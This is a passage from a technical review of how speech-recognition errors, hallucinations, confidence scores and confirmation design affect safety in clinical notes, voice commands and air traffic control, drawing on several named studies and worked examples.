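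The doubling is much larger than chance would produce in 272 dialogues. Its exact size is less certain, because there were slightly fewer unsafe notes at 10 dB than at 15 dB, even though the noise was stronger at 10 dB.

The scoring is a weakness. Physicians checked the reference facts, but Jiang and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-5.2's scores with clinicians' own ratings of the notes. Ellis and colleagues did make that comparison for their judge. A judge that is too strict or too lenient would probably be equally so for clean and noisy versions, so the missing comparison casts more doubt on the level of 27% than on the increase.

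Even without added noise, Whisper got about one word in six wrong, one dialogue in five had a negation error, and more than one note in eight was unsafe. Few hospitals would accept a system with these error rates, so the experiment shows how mild noise affects a weak AI scribe. A better one might be affected less.

The explanation is the weakest part. Jiang and colleagues attribute the damage to small changes that reverse the clinical meaning, with negations as the main example. In one case, the patient says they don't see a larger circular rash, but the recognizer drops the "don't" and the note records the rash as a finding. However, at 15 dB only 3 more dialogues had a negation error, while 37 more notes were unsafe. Between 15 and 10 dB, negation errors appeared in another 16 dialogues, but there were 4 fewer unsafe notes. Although the count misses further negation errors in a dialogue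 that already had one, these figures don't support negations as the main cause at 15 dB.

Other errors must account for much of the increase. Numbers and units are candidates. In the paper's examples, "the last two hours" became "the last two days", and three or four flights of stairs became three or four steps. The paper doesn't report how common these errors were, but it does report that at 15 dB, 44% of notes had at least one false safety-critical flag that the clean version didn't have.

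Misheard words may not explain all the new errors in the notes. At 15 dB, each additional word error came with about 2.7 new errors in the facts of the note, which is a high average even though one wrong word can affect several facts. Part of the reason may be that WER is a net figure. If noise corrects one word and spoils another, the WER stays the same while the note may change. The language model may also have written a different note because its input had changed slightly. A control with harmless changes to the transcript, such as a few missing "um"s, would have separated these effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

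### Why quoting the transcript is not enough

Jiang and colleagues also tried to make the notes safer without retraining either model. The language model has to attach a word-for-word quote from the transcript to every safety-relevant field. A second pass with the same model removes statements that the transcript doesn't support. A simple program then discards any quote that doesn't appear exactly in the transcript, and a high-stakes field with no remaining quote becomes blank.

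At 5 dB, this method reduced unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5% with ambient noise and from 91.5% to 71.0% with background speech. It requires few resources, but a third of the notes with ambient noise were still unsafe, more than twice the share for clean audio.

The check compares the note with the transcript, so it can only catch what the language model added. If the patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash" and the transcript reads "I see that larger circular rash", the language model can quote the wrong sentence exactly. The quote passes the check, and a reader may trust the false finding more than one without a quote because it appears to be supported by the patient's own words. Catching this error requires checking the audio or asking the patient.

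If the program deletes an unsupported allergy entry, the next reader may take the empty field to mean the patient has no allergies, so the form should show "not established" instead.

### Which words change a command

A tester can measure how much a single negation matters by changing it and nothing else. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) did this in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* with a method they call SpeechEvalX. Their test system turns spoken requests, such as "Set the temperature to 22", into structured commands. Replacing "22" with "32" changes the command, but replacing "the" with "a" does not.

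They used 210 requests that allowed one edit of every kind, and ran each version through Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model:

| Edited word | Harmed | Rescued | Net loss in correct commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 points |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 points |
| Name of a person, place, product or account | 40 | 4 | 17.1 points |
| Word that selects the kind of action | 30 | 4 | 12.4 points |
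| Other value in the command | 24 | 4 | 9.5 points |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 points |
| Other noncritical word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 points |

Editing a negation did about nine times as much harm as editing a function word. Results were similar with a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B. This is much better evidence for the danger of misheard negations than the clinical stress test, because nothing else in the sentence changed. However, it comes from short commands to a voice assistant, and a clinical conversation may repeat a fact often enough for a language model to recover it.

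Most of the wrong commands that the edits caused were still valid. Of the 216 harmed pairs, 6 produced output that the software couldn't read, and another 48 had missing or invalid parts. A format check could have stopped these 54. In the other 162, three quarters of the total, the command was valid but the system used the wrong tool or value, acted when it should have done nothing, or did nothing when it should have acted.

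How often a recognizer makes each kind of error matters as well. Wang and colleagues ran synthetic speech for a larger set of 594 requests through three recognizers and looked at the errors that occurred without any editing:

| Word affected | Transcripts with such an error | Followed by a wrong command |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 42 | 20 (48%) |
| Number | 104 | 35 (34%) |
| Name | 128 | 37 (29%) |
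| Function word | 201 | 19 (9%) |

Individually, negation errors were the most dangerous, but name errors preceded more wrong commands because they were three times as common. One transcript can appear in several rows, so some failures listed under "function word" may have been caused by a wrong number in the same sentence.

WER ranked the three recognizers correctly in this test. The one with the lowest WER, 6.3%, led to the right command 74.9% of the time, and the one with the highest, 8.1%, did so 71.9% of the time. With perfect transcripts the figure was 82.3%. So WER can help to choose between recognizers on the same material, but it doesn't measure how much harm the remaining errors do.

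Wang and colleagues also tested how well different descriptions of an edit predict a wrong command. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. The size and type of the edit scored 0.62. Adding measures of meaning raised this to 0.70, a simple mark for "critical word" to 0.73, and the exact kind of critical word to 0.78. A list of critical words is therefore more useful if it separates numbers, names and negations.

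### Weighting errors by their consequences

Once testers know which items matter most, they can give those items more weight in the score. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this for air traffic control in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*. They asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each part of an instruction. Callsign, altitude and runway received a weight of 1.0, heading 0.8, conditions such as "after passing RIVER" 0.5, radio frequency and speed 0.4, and the name of the control unit 0.2.

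They then compared two ways to combine these weights. For each item i that belongs to an instruction, wᵢ is its weight, and mᵢ is 1 if the system recovered it correctly and 0 if it didn't. The linear score is the recovered share of the total weight:

linear score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The geometric score works with logarithms, so that one serious miss pulls down the whole result:

geometric score = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

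Here ε is a tiny number, 0.00001, which avoids the logarithm of zero. If the system makes a single mistake, and the item carries a share s of the total weight, the formulas reduce to

linear score = 1 − s  and  geometric score ≈ εˢ

In the example from the beginning, "descend flight level 240" is misheard as 250. Chang and colleagues give this error a linear score of 0.68 and a geometric score of 0.02. A weight of 1.0 for the altitude out of a total of 3.1 reproduces both figures, since 2.1/3.1 is 0.68 and 0.00001 to the power of 1/3.1 is 0.02. The linear score is as high as 0.68 because the callsign and the rest of the instruction were correct, but the instruction is still no use if the aircraft ends up at the wrong altitude. A wrong control unit, "tower" instead of "ground", has a linear score of 0.92 and a geometric score of 0.39.

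The geometric score matches controllers' judgments more closely than the other two scores do. Controllers rated how well each of 200 system outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction, with five ratings per output. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.44 with a standard score that treats all items equally.

The score depends heavily on ε, so 0.02 doesn't mean that the output is 2% safe. If ε were 0.001 instead of 0.00001, the same wrong flight level would score 0.11. Chang and colleagues report that their scores stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, which seems inconsistent with the formula. The ranking of systems may well be stable, but a pass mark of, say, 0.9 would be meaningless unless the buyer also fixed ε.

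In both formulas, mᵢ is also 0 whether the altitude is missing or wrong. A controller may notice an empty altitude field on a radar display and fill it in, but 250 in place of 240 looks plausible. A safety test should therefore count missing and wrong altitudes separately.

The weights are opinions, and they depend on the job. Earlier in the year, Chang's group had tried a simpler, linear version in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), for which five tower controllers from Beijing weighted the parts of ground instructions. They gave conditions a weight of 0.95, almost twice the later figure. That makes sense on the ground, where "hold short of the runway" may be the most important part of the message. Weights chosen for one application therefore can't be reused for a new one.

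### Separating recognition from understanding

When a spoken instruction produces the wrong action, the recognizer may have transcribed it incorrectly, or the next program may have misinterpreted a correct transcript. These faults need different repairs. Testers can separate them by running the later steps twice on the same instruction, once with the recognizer's transcript and once with a correct human transcript.

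The clearest figures come from HAAWAII, a European project to detect wrong readbacks automatically. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, measured how many commands a rule-based program extracted correctly for London approach and for Icelandic en-route airspace. The last two columns, in percentage points, follow from their results:

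| Speakers | WER | Correct from recognized text | Correct from perfect transcript | Lost in understanding | Lost in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London controllers | 2.8% | 93.2% | 96.4% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| London pilots | 7.1% | 79.9% | 91.5% | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Icelandic controllers | 2.9% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Icelandic pilots | 10.4% | 71.3% | 88.3% | 11.7 | 17.0 |

For the Icelandic pilots, recognition errors lowered the share of commands extracted correctly by 17 percentage points, but a perfect recognizer would still leave almost 12% of commands missing or wrong. For the Icelandic controllers, misrecognized words cause few of the command errors, so better rules for extracting commands would help far more than a lower WER. The two groups of controllers had almost the same WER, so no one could tell from WER alone that the Icelandic system needs a different fix.

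In one understanding failure, a controller told a pilot to resume normal speed "on conversion", which means when the aircraft switches from one way of measuring speed to another, perhaps 20 minutes later. The program couldn't interpret the phrase, so it left the timing out of the command it extracted. Pilots also shorten what they say, so the program has to work out that "thirty eight" may mean flight level 380.

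Helmke and colleagues also report the share of commands extracted wrongly, separately from the share extracted correctly. For London pilots, 3.1% of commands were extracted wrongly from perfect transcripts and 11.5% from recognized text. Recognition errors thus put false values into the record as well as leaving gaps for a controller to fill.

A language model may get little right when it works from transcripts made by a recognizer that isn't suited to the speech. In the ground control study, GPT-4o-mini had a linear risk score of 0.45 (out of 1) on clean transcripts and 0.07 on transcripts from Whisper large. It got everything right in 16% of messages with clean transcripts and in none with Whisper's. Standard Whisper models make very many errors on air traffic speech without further training, so these results don't predict how an adapted system would perform. They do show that a vendor's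 results for the language model on clean text can't replace a test that begins with audio.

### Listing the critical words in a new application

A list of critical words makes all these tests possible, and each application needs its own. Chang and colleagues recommend starting from the actions in the new field and having experts judge the consequences. For an ambulance service that wants to record drugs by voice, the work might go like this:

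1. List what the text can cause. Here it might add a drug to the record, add an allergy, or trigger an advance warning to the hospital.

2. For each action, list the items that must be right. A drug entry needs the drug, dose, unit, route and time. Then add the words that decide whether the action applies at all, or when, such as "no", "not", "stopped", "if" and "after".

3. Collect what crews really say. They may say "point five" or "half a milligram", and "he's had his adrenaline" instead of "adrenaline given". Recordings and experienced staff are better sources than the manual.

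4. Look for mistakes that would produce another valid entry. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and may both be possible doses. These pairs deserve more test phrases than a mistake that results in nonsense, which someone is likely to notice.

5. Ask the people who would act on the record to rate the consequences. They should first do so separately, since even two clinicians in the study by Ellis and colleagues disagreed about one error in five. If half the raters call an error harmless and the others call it dangerous, an average rating hides a question that the service needs to settle.

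6. Check the list with single edits. Change one word at a time in correct transcripts, run them through the frozen later steps, and look for surprises. Some words on the list may turn out to have no effect on the record. Others may be missing from it, because even edits to function words harmed 8 of 210 commands in SpeechEvalX.

7. Score each kind of item separately, as the number wrong divided by the number spoken. If crews say 400 doses and the system records 6 incorrectly, the error rate for doses is 1.5%, whatever the WER. Count blank and wrong entries separately.

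The service should repeat the single edits whenever the vendor changes the language model, its instructions or the form. Such a change may alter which mistakes reach the patient's record, even if the recognizer makes the same mistakes as before.

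## Detecting errors that read as correct text

A service can use a list of critical words to identify which errors would do harm, but someone still has to notice those errors when they occur. The hardest to notice are silent errors, which the system doesn't flag and which look like correct text in the transcript. If a controller says "descend flight level two four zero" and the recognizer writes "descend fright level two for zero", any reader can see the mistake, but "descend flight level two five zero" would look correct.

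### How a wrong transcript comes to look right

Some errors read as correct text because the recognizer favors likely words and tends to replace a blurred word with one that fits the sentence. Slips of the tongue show how strong this effect can be, because the spoken word differs from the expected one. Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, ran podcasts containing 5,300 slips through WhisperX, a version of Whisper for long recordings. When a speaker got a sound in a word wrong, the transcript had the intended word in 81% of cases and the mispronunciation in 2%. Even when the speaker said a different word, such as "username" instead of "password", the transcript had the intended word in 43% of cases. These figures are approximate, because the program that sorted the transcripts was right in about 85% of spot checks.

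The intended word appeared much more often when the speaker broke off partway through the wrong one. Alderete and colleagues suggest that part of a word provides less evidence for that word than the whole would, so context has more influence. But speakers who break off often say the right word next, which probably explains part of the difference.

A speech recognizer can hide a speaker's mistake by transcribing the expected word or number instead of the one spoken. Podcast listeners may welcome this, but when a doctor dictates the wrong dose or a pilot reads back the wrong altitude, someone needs to see the mistake.

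When the audio contains no speech, a sequence-generating model such as Whisper may still output likely text. It can avoid this only by ending the transcript, which is what it does worst, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026).

Deletions leave no visible gap in the text. If the recognizer drops the first word of "no chest pain", the reader sees only "chest pain".

A language model that turns the transcript into a note can also remove the signs of an error. If the recognizer writes "met oh pro lol fifty", a reader knows to check it. The language model may change this to "metoprolol 50 mg" or "metformin 500 mg", and either one looks like an ordinary prescription to the reader.

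### Text where nobody spoke

Much of the later work on hallucinations builds on *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. They then checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said.

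Hallucinations appeared in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added a step with egg wash. Someone who hadn't heard the recording could easily have believed either transcript.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the hallucinated transcripts as harmful because they contained violence, invented people or illnesses, or false authority such as made-up web addresses. The team judged harm from the content and didn't observe anyone acting on it. The 1.4% hallucination rate is probably too low, because the method misses any hallucination that was identical in both transcriptions.

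Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings from other speakers. Pauses are a likely reason for the higher rate. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. In the team's statistical model, the difference in silence alone raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, so pauses don't explain most cases.

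By December 2023, Whisper still hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 recordings, which the team attributed to updates to the model. Five other companies' recognizers hallucinated on none of them. This result is too weak to support the team's conclusion that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because the team had selected the recordings because Whisper failed on them, and another recognizer might have failed on different ones.

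Newer recognizers can produce text from audio that contains no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, includes a test on files that contain only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, but its developers also built the test set.

WER can't measure this problem because it divides by the number of spoken words, which is zero here. Testers instead count the recordings that produce any text, and their results vary widely. For Whisper large-v3 on sounds without speech, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 40.3%, as cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation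 via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives a starting rate of 86.88%. Zolkepli found 89.9% when counting only words, and 100% when also counting a stray full stop. The sounds and settings differed too, so a rate means little unless the tester says what was played and what counted as text.

Ordinary test sets don't show the problem because their makers cut out the parts without speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for clear failures, meaning words where a voice detector found no speech, or the same output repeated six or more times in a row. These appeared in 54.7% of clips from a collection of uncut YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos that was cut to the speech. An ambulance service should therefore record long stretches without speech, with the engine and siren running,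 and count every word the recognizer writes.

### Keeping the recognizer quiet

The simplest remedies don't change the model. A voice detector can send it only the parts of the recording that contain speech, although it may also cut off a quiet answer. A filter can delete phrases that Whisper often invents, and Barański and colleagues compiled a list of them, the "Bag of Hallucinations". The filter works for stock phrases, such as "thanks for watching" at the end of a consultation, but not for an invented sentence that fits the conversation.

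*Calm-Whisper* (2025) seems optimistic in arguing that reviewers can recognize most hallucinations that appear within speech. In one of Koenecke's examples, a speaker tells a story about a girl who calls her dad to rescue a cat, and the transcript adds "That's my daughter." In a medical history, a sentence like that would look like a fact about the family.

Whisper also has built-in checks, including an estimate of the probability that a stretch of audio contains no speech. But in OpenAI's published code, Whisper keeps the stretch if the text it produced has a high enough average probability, so a fluent hallucination can override the check. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, doesn't offer these checks at all. A buyer should therefore test the installed product, even if its model has good published results.

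Other teams change the model or intervene while it runs. *Calm-Whisper* reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on non-speech audio, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues found that the encoder's internal values can be used to distinguish recordings that lead to hallucinations from those that don't. By shifting these values, they reduced the share of non-speech recordings for which large-v3 produced text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small increase in errors on real speech.

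A model can also become too quiet. The Malaysian company Mesolitica trained a Whisper model partly on non-speech audio with empty transcripts, and it hallucinated much less but also lost real speech. Zolkepli, who works for another Malaysian company, tried to avoid this by adding synthetic recordings of the very phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model also saw cases where someone really said them:

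| Version of Whisper | Words written on 42 silent clips | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Mesolitica's turbo model, trained with non-speech audio | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best model, trained with both | 2.4% | 82.7% |

Adding the spoken phrases to training raised recovery in 32 of 33 pairs of models that differed only in that addition, which is good evidence for the method. The gain may be smaller on real voices because the test phrases, like those used in training, were synthetic. The best model also still wrote words for 47.8% of a harder set of real recordings that contained no voice.

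Anyone buying a "hallucination-free" recognizer should ask how often it writes text when nobody is speaking and how many short spoken phrases it misses, with both figures taken from the same test.

### Short answers that disappear

A recognizer can lose a patient's answer even in a quiet room. Atiku and colleagues report in their review that recognizers lose or distort over 90% of sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", citing *Mm-hm, Uh-uh* (Tran, Latif and colleagues, 2023). The original study is more specific than this summary suggests.

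Tran's team had transcripts of 36 primary care visits from 2007 to 2009. Two native English speakers read them aloud in a sound studio, and in November 2021 the team ran the recordings through Google's and Amazon's recognizers for clinical conversations. The visits contained 3,284 such sounds. Most were fillers or signs that someone was paying attention, but 76 carried clinical information, for example as the answer to a question about earlier operations. The rate of over 90% applies to these 76:

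| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| WER for ordinary words | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Error rate for all common sounds of this kind | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Error rate for the 76 with clinical information | 94.7% | 98.7% |

The 76 sounds make up 0.06% of all the words, so missing every one would raise a recognizer's WER by less than 0.1 percentage points. Yet they amount to about two answers per visit, nearly all from the patient.

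Amazon's recognizer deleted about three quarters of the "mm-hm" answers. The question then remains in the transcript with no reply, and a language model that writes the note has to omit the answer or guess it. Google's recognizer usually wrote something else. Tran and colleagues consider the meaning lost in all of Google's errors, which may be too strict, because its most common replacement for "mm-hm" across all the recordings was "um-hum", which many readers would take as a yes.

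None of the 76 answers was transcribed as its opposite. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and only six of the answers were "uh-uh", meaning no. But elsewhere in the recordings, Google's recognizer wrote "huh-uh" for "uh-huh" four times, and the two usually mean opposite things.

These recognizers are almost five years old, and current ones may do better. On the other hand, the studio recordings had no background noise, and both speakers read from a script. The study also examined only the transcripts, so it doesn't show how many lost answers would have led to a wrong note. A buyer can easily run a similar test. Staff can record 100 yes/no questions, have volunteers answer with "mm-hm" or "uh-uh", and count how many answers are right, wrong or missing in the note.

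### What a confidence score measures

Since the text itself gives no warning, many systems rely on a confidence score, the recognizer's own estimate of the probability that a word or command is correct. The usual starting point is the probability that the decoder gave to each piece of text it chose. If a word consists of several pieces, the system can multiply their probabilities or take the lowest one. For a whole utterance of T pieces, a common choice is the geometric mean:

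score = exp( (1/T) × Σ ln pₜ )

where pₜ is the probability of piece t. This average can hide one doubtful word. Suppose the recognizer writes "descend flight level two five zero" with these invented probabilities:

| descend | flight | level | two | five | zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The utterance gets an average score of 0.90, although the digit that decides the altitude is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. For commands, the lowest score among the critical words is a safer measure than the average.

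Some recognizers also keep lower-scoring candidate words. *ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds a dataset from radio transcripts that list several candidate words for each step, each with a score, but its software keeps only the top candidate. If an altitude has "five" at 0.55 and "four" at 0.43, a display could instead show the controller both altitudes.

Word scores cannot reveal a deletion, because a missing word has no score. One possible check is to compare the timing of the transcribed words with the output of a voice detector. Where the detector finds speech but the transcript has no words, an answer may have been lost, or a relative may have been talking in the background.

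The score can come from a different model than the recognizer that produced the text. WhisperX takes its scores from wav2vec 2.0, which lines up the finished text with the sound. An invented sentence should get a low score because no sound matches it. But a wav2vec 2.0 model did much worse than Whisper on noisy speech in the test by de Oliveira and colleagues, so it would probably give low scores to many correct words too.

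### Checking and using the scores

A score of 0.9 is only useful if about 90% of the outputs with that score are correct. To check this calibration, a tester sorts the outputs into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error combines the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share correct_b − average score_b |

Here n_b is the number of outputs in band b, and N is the total. The following invented example has 1,000 spoken commands in quiet and 1,000 in noise:

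| Score | Quiet: commands | Average score | Correct | Noise: commands | Average score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 850 | 0.98 | 833 (98%) | 600 | 0.96 | 510 (85%) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.82 | 82 (82%) | 250 | 0.81 | 165 (66%) |
| Below 0.7 | 50 | 0.50 | 25 (50%) | 150 | 0.50 | 45 (30%) |

In quiet, the scores match the results exactly, so the calibration error is 0. In noise it is 0.13, because the scores are too high in every band.

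Now suppose the system accepts commands with a score of at least 0.9 and asks the user to repeat the others:

| | Quiet | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong commands in total | 60 | 280 |
| Errors caught | 43 | 190 |
| Correct commands rejected | 107 | 210 |
| Errors that pass | 17 | 90 |
| Share of accepted commands that are wrong | 2% | 15% |

The threshold catches about 70% of errors in both conditions, but in noise five times as many errors get through, and an accepted command is more than seven times as likely to be wrong. Users also have to repeat 400 commands instead of 150, although the system had recognized more than half of the 400 correctly. A vendor could still cite the 70% figure to say that the threshold works equally well in noise.

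A lower threshold annoys people less. At 0.7, the system would reject only 25 correct commands in quiet, but 35 errors would pass instead of 17. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If a wrong command that passes is L times as bad as an unnecessary repetition, and p is the probability that the command is correct, accepting it is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L < 1, or p > 1 − 1/L

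With L = 10 the threshold is 0.9, and with L = 100 it is 0.99. These thresholds only work if p is a real probability. In the noisy example, commands that score above 0.9 are correct only 85% of the time. With L = 10, the system should reject them all, so voice entry isn't worth using in that noise.

There are good reasons to expect such overconfidence in noise. Developers often tune scores on recordings that are cleaner than the real setting. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs zᵢ by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

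pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A value of T above 1 lowers the high scores. In the example, only the scores in noise need to be lowered, so no single T suits both quiet and noise.

The confidence score also depends on how likely each phrase was before the recognizer processed the audio. Suppose noise completely covers the middle digit of the altitude, which can only be "two five zero" or "two four zero", and the first is 20 times as common in past traffic. The score for "five" is then 20/21, or 0.95, even though the audio gave no information about that digit. Over many ordinary instructions, that score is about right. But whenever the controller says "two four zero" under that noise, the system displays the wrong altitude with high confidence. Calibration tests therefore need to report results separately for unusual commands, digits and negations, and for each signal-to-noise ratio in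 the test grid.

Good calibration isn't enough either. A system that gave every command in the quiet example a score of 0.94 would be perfectly calibrated, because 94% of them are correct, but no threshold could separate the correct commands from the wrong ones. Testers should also measure how often a wrong command gets a lower score than a correct one.

In air traffic recordings, the best threshold can change from one site to another, so a vendor's default may need adjusting. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, in *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication*, combined scores for the words with scores for their interpretation. They then looked for the threshold that best balanced wrong and missing results, giving more weight to wrong ones because the controllers mostly wanted few errors. The best threshold was generally between 70% and 80% for callsigns,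 but 95% for ground traffic at Frankfurt.

### Checking against the radar

Outside knowledge can reveal errors that a confidence score misses. A controller normally speaks only to aircraft in the area, so a transcribed callsign that matches none of them is probably wrong. Helmke and colleagues tested this with recordings from Frankfurt, Vienna, London and Iceland. They gave the program that interprets the transcript a list of aircraft likely to receive instructions, which averaged 9 to 51 callsigns depending on the site. The list raised the share of correctly recognized commands by more than 20 percentage points.

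Some of that gain comes from resolving shortened callsigns rather than repairing recognition errors. Pilots and controllers often shorten callsigns, and even a perfect transcript of a shortened callsign doesn't identify the aircraft without a list of full callsigns.

The program also checks whether each command makes sense. A radio frequency must be one that the sector uses, and an air pressure setting must have four digits. When a command fails a check, the program tries to interpret the words differently. For London pilots, this raised the share of correct commands from 83.6% to 84.8% and lowered the share of wrong ones from 7.2% to 6.7%. The improvement is small, probably because many wrong values are still valid and pass the checks, as flight level 250 would.

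The list can be incomplete. In the Vienna simulation, only 0.02% of the callsigns that received commands were missing from it, but in real Icelandic traffic 5.5% were. The Icelandic system had radar data but no flight plans, and its list left out every aircraft with the callsign "arctic eagle". Li and colleagues had the same problem with other radio recordings and had to add missing callsigns by hand.

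If the right callsign is missing from the list, the program may find no match, and the controller can fill it in. It is more dangerous if the program picks the closest match instead. The command then goes to the wrong aircraft's label, and since that aircraft exists, the callsign passes every later check against the radar.

The program can choose the wrong callsign even when the right one is on the list. In one case from the HAAWAII project, a controller said "lufthansa four four six" and the recognizer wrote "lufthansa four five six". Lufthansa 446 and 457 were both in the area, and each differed from the transcript by one digit. The program chose 457 because it had recognized that callsign in a transmission five seconds earlier.

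A safer program would leave the callsign blank when two aircraft fit equally well, and would limit how far a match may differ from the transcript. It should also keep the recognizer's original version of the callsign. If the system used the radar list to choose the callsign, checking it against that list cannot show that the choice was correct.

Using the previous message as context creates a similar problem with readbacks. Including the controller's instruction helped the program interpret pilots' shortened replies. But if the system is meant to detect wrong readbacks, the same context may cause it to transcribe the instruction instead of the pilot's mistake.

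In medicine, the patient's medication list could serve as the outside knowledge. It would help with the names of drugs the patient already takes, but a newly prescribed drug isn't on the list yet. The system therefore has to accept unlisted drugs, perhaps after asking for confirmation.

### Letting a language model correct the transcript

A language model can also correct some errors in the transcript before anyone uses it. It will probably change "met oh pro lol" to "metoprolol", because few other words fit. But it can't determine from the text whether "two five zero" should be "two four zero", because both make sense. So it is most likely to correct errors that a reader would have noticed anyway.

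In a made-up example, 60 of 1,000 transcripts are wrong, 40 of them visibly and 20 silently. The language model repairs 24 of the visible errors and turns the other 16 into sensible but wrong text. It leaves the 20 silent errors alone and adds silent errors to 9 transcripts that were correct. The number of wrong transcripts falls from 60 to 45, but the number that are silently wrong rises from 20 to 45.

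Critical details can also disappear when a language model rewrites a message. Li and colleagues had a model write short descriptions of radio messages from the transcripts and callsigns. Only 71.3% of the descriptions mentioned the callsign, and 51.6% preserved the numbers. The model was describing the messages rather than correcting them, and a description can omit a number without being false. In a check of 25 descriptions, 92% were faithful to the transcript. Still, the model wrote acceptable aviation English while omitting many details that a controller needs, so good wording doesn't show that a corrected transcript is complete.

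A test of automatic correction should count repaired and newly introduced errors separately, and report how many of the remaining errors look correct. It should also include plenty of correct transcripts, because a test set made up only of errors can't show how often the language model makes correct text wrong.

Restricting what the model may change reduces the risk. It could be limited to the recognizer's own candidates, so that it could replace "five" with "four" if "four" was a close second, but couldn't introduce a number that wasn't among them. For doses, altitudes and negations, it could mark a doubtful word instead of changing it. The system should also keep the original transcript and show every change. Similarly, when the language model found a callsign mismatch, Li's team recorded the proposed correction and left the transcript unchanged.

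## Confirming what was heard before acting

When a recognizer writes "two five zero" for "two four zero" with a high confidence score, neither the text nor the score reveals the mistake. The speaker knows what they said, so the system can check with them before acting. Each check takes time, and people don't always object when the system is wrong.

Suppose a paramedic says "morphine two milligrams" for the patient's record. The system has five options:

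| Option | What the paramedic sees or hears | If the paramedic doesn't react |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | Nothing | The entry stands |
| Act and show the result | "Morphine 2 mg" appears on a screen | The entry stands |
| Confirm implicitly, within the next reply | "Two milligrams of morphine. By which route?" | The entry stands |
| Ask explicitly | "Two milligrams of morphine, is that right?" | Nothing goes into the record |
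| Require a second channel | "Morphine 2 mg" on a screen, with a button to press | Nothing goes into the record |

The last column matters most for safety. An explicit question or a button blocks an error unless someone confirms it, while the other options let it through unless someone objects.

### When asking is worth it

Let q be the probability that the command is wrong, d the chance that asking reveals the error, C the cost of the error and A the cost of asking. Acting at once has an expected cost of q × C. Asking always costs A, and the errors that it fails to reveal still cost q × (1 − d) × C. Asking is therefore the better choice when

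q × d × C > A

The threshold for confidence scores in the previous section was a simpler version, which assumed that a repetition always reveals the error.

Two invented commands show how much the result depends on C. A driver asks for a cabin temperature of 22 degrees, with a 5% chance of a recognition error. Noticing a wrong temperature and repeating the command takes about 10 seconds. A nurse tells an infusion pump to give a dose, with a 1% chance of a recognition error. Nobody can remove the drug once the pump has given it, so suppose the hospital would accept 10,000 seconds of extra confirmation time to prevent one wrong dose. Confirming by spoken question takes 3 seconds and reveals 90% of errors, while confirming with an on-screen button takes 6 seconds and reveals 99%.

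For the temperature, q × d × C is 0.05 × 0.9 × 10, or 0.45 seconds, which is less than the 3 seconds that the question takes. For the dose it is 0.01 × 0.9 × 10,000, or 90 seconds, so the pump should ask. The total expected costs also show which kind of check is best:

| | Temperature | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.5 s | 100 s |
| Spoken question | 3.05 s | 13 s |
| Screen and button | 6.005 s | 7 s |

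The car should change the temperature without asking, and the pump should require a button press. In the car, a 3-second spoken question is worthwhile only if the recognizer is wrong at least a third of the time. At the pump, the same question is worthwhile even if the recognizer is wrong only once in 3,000 doses. A confidence threshold that suits one command can therefore be badly wrong for another, even in the same device.

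Designers usually set their thresholds by intuition, so Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, estimated these consequences from recorded conversations with a navigation system, counting the extra syllables that the user and system had to speak. That measure works if the worst outcome is a longer conversation, but in a safety application people must also put a value on harm.

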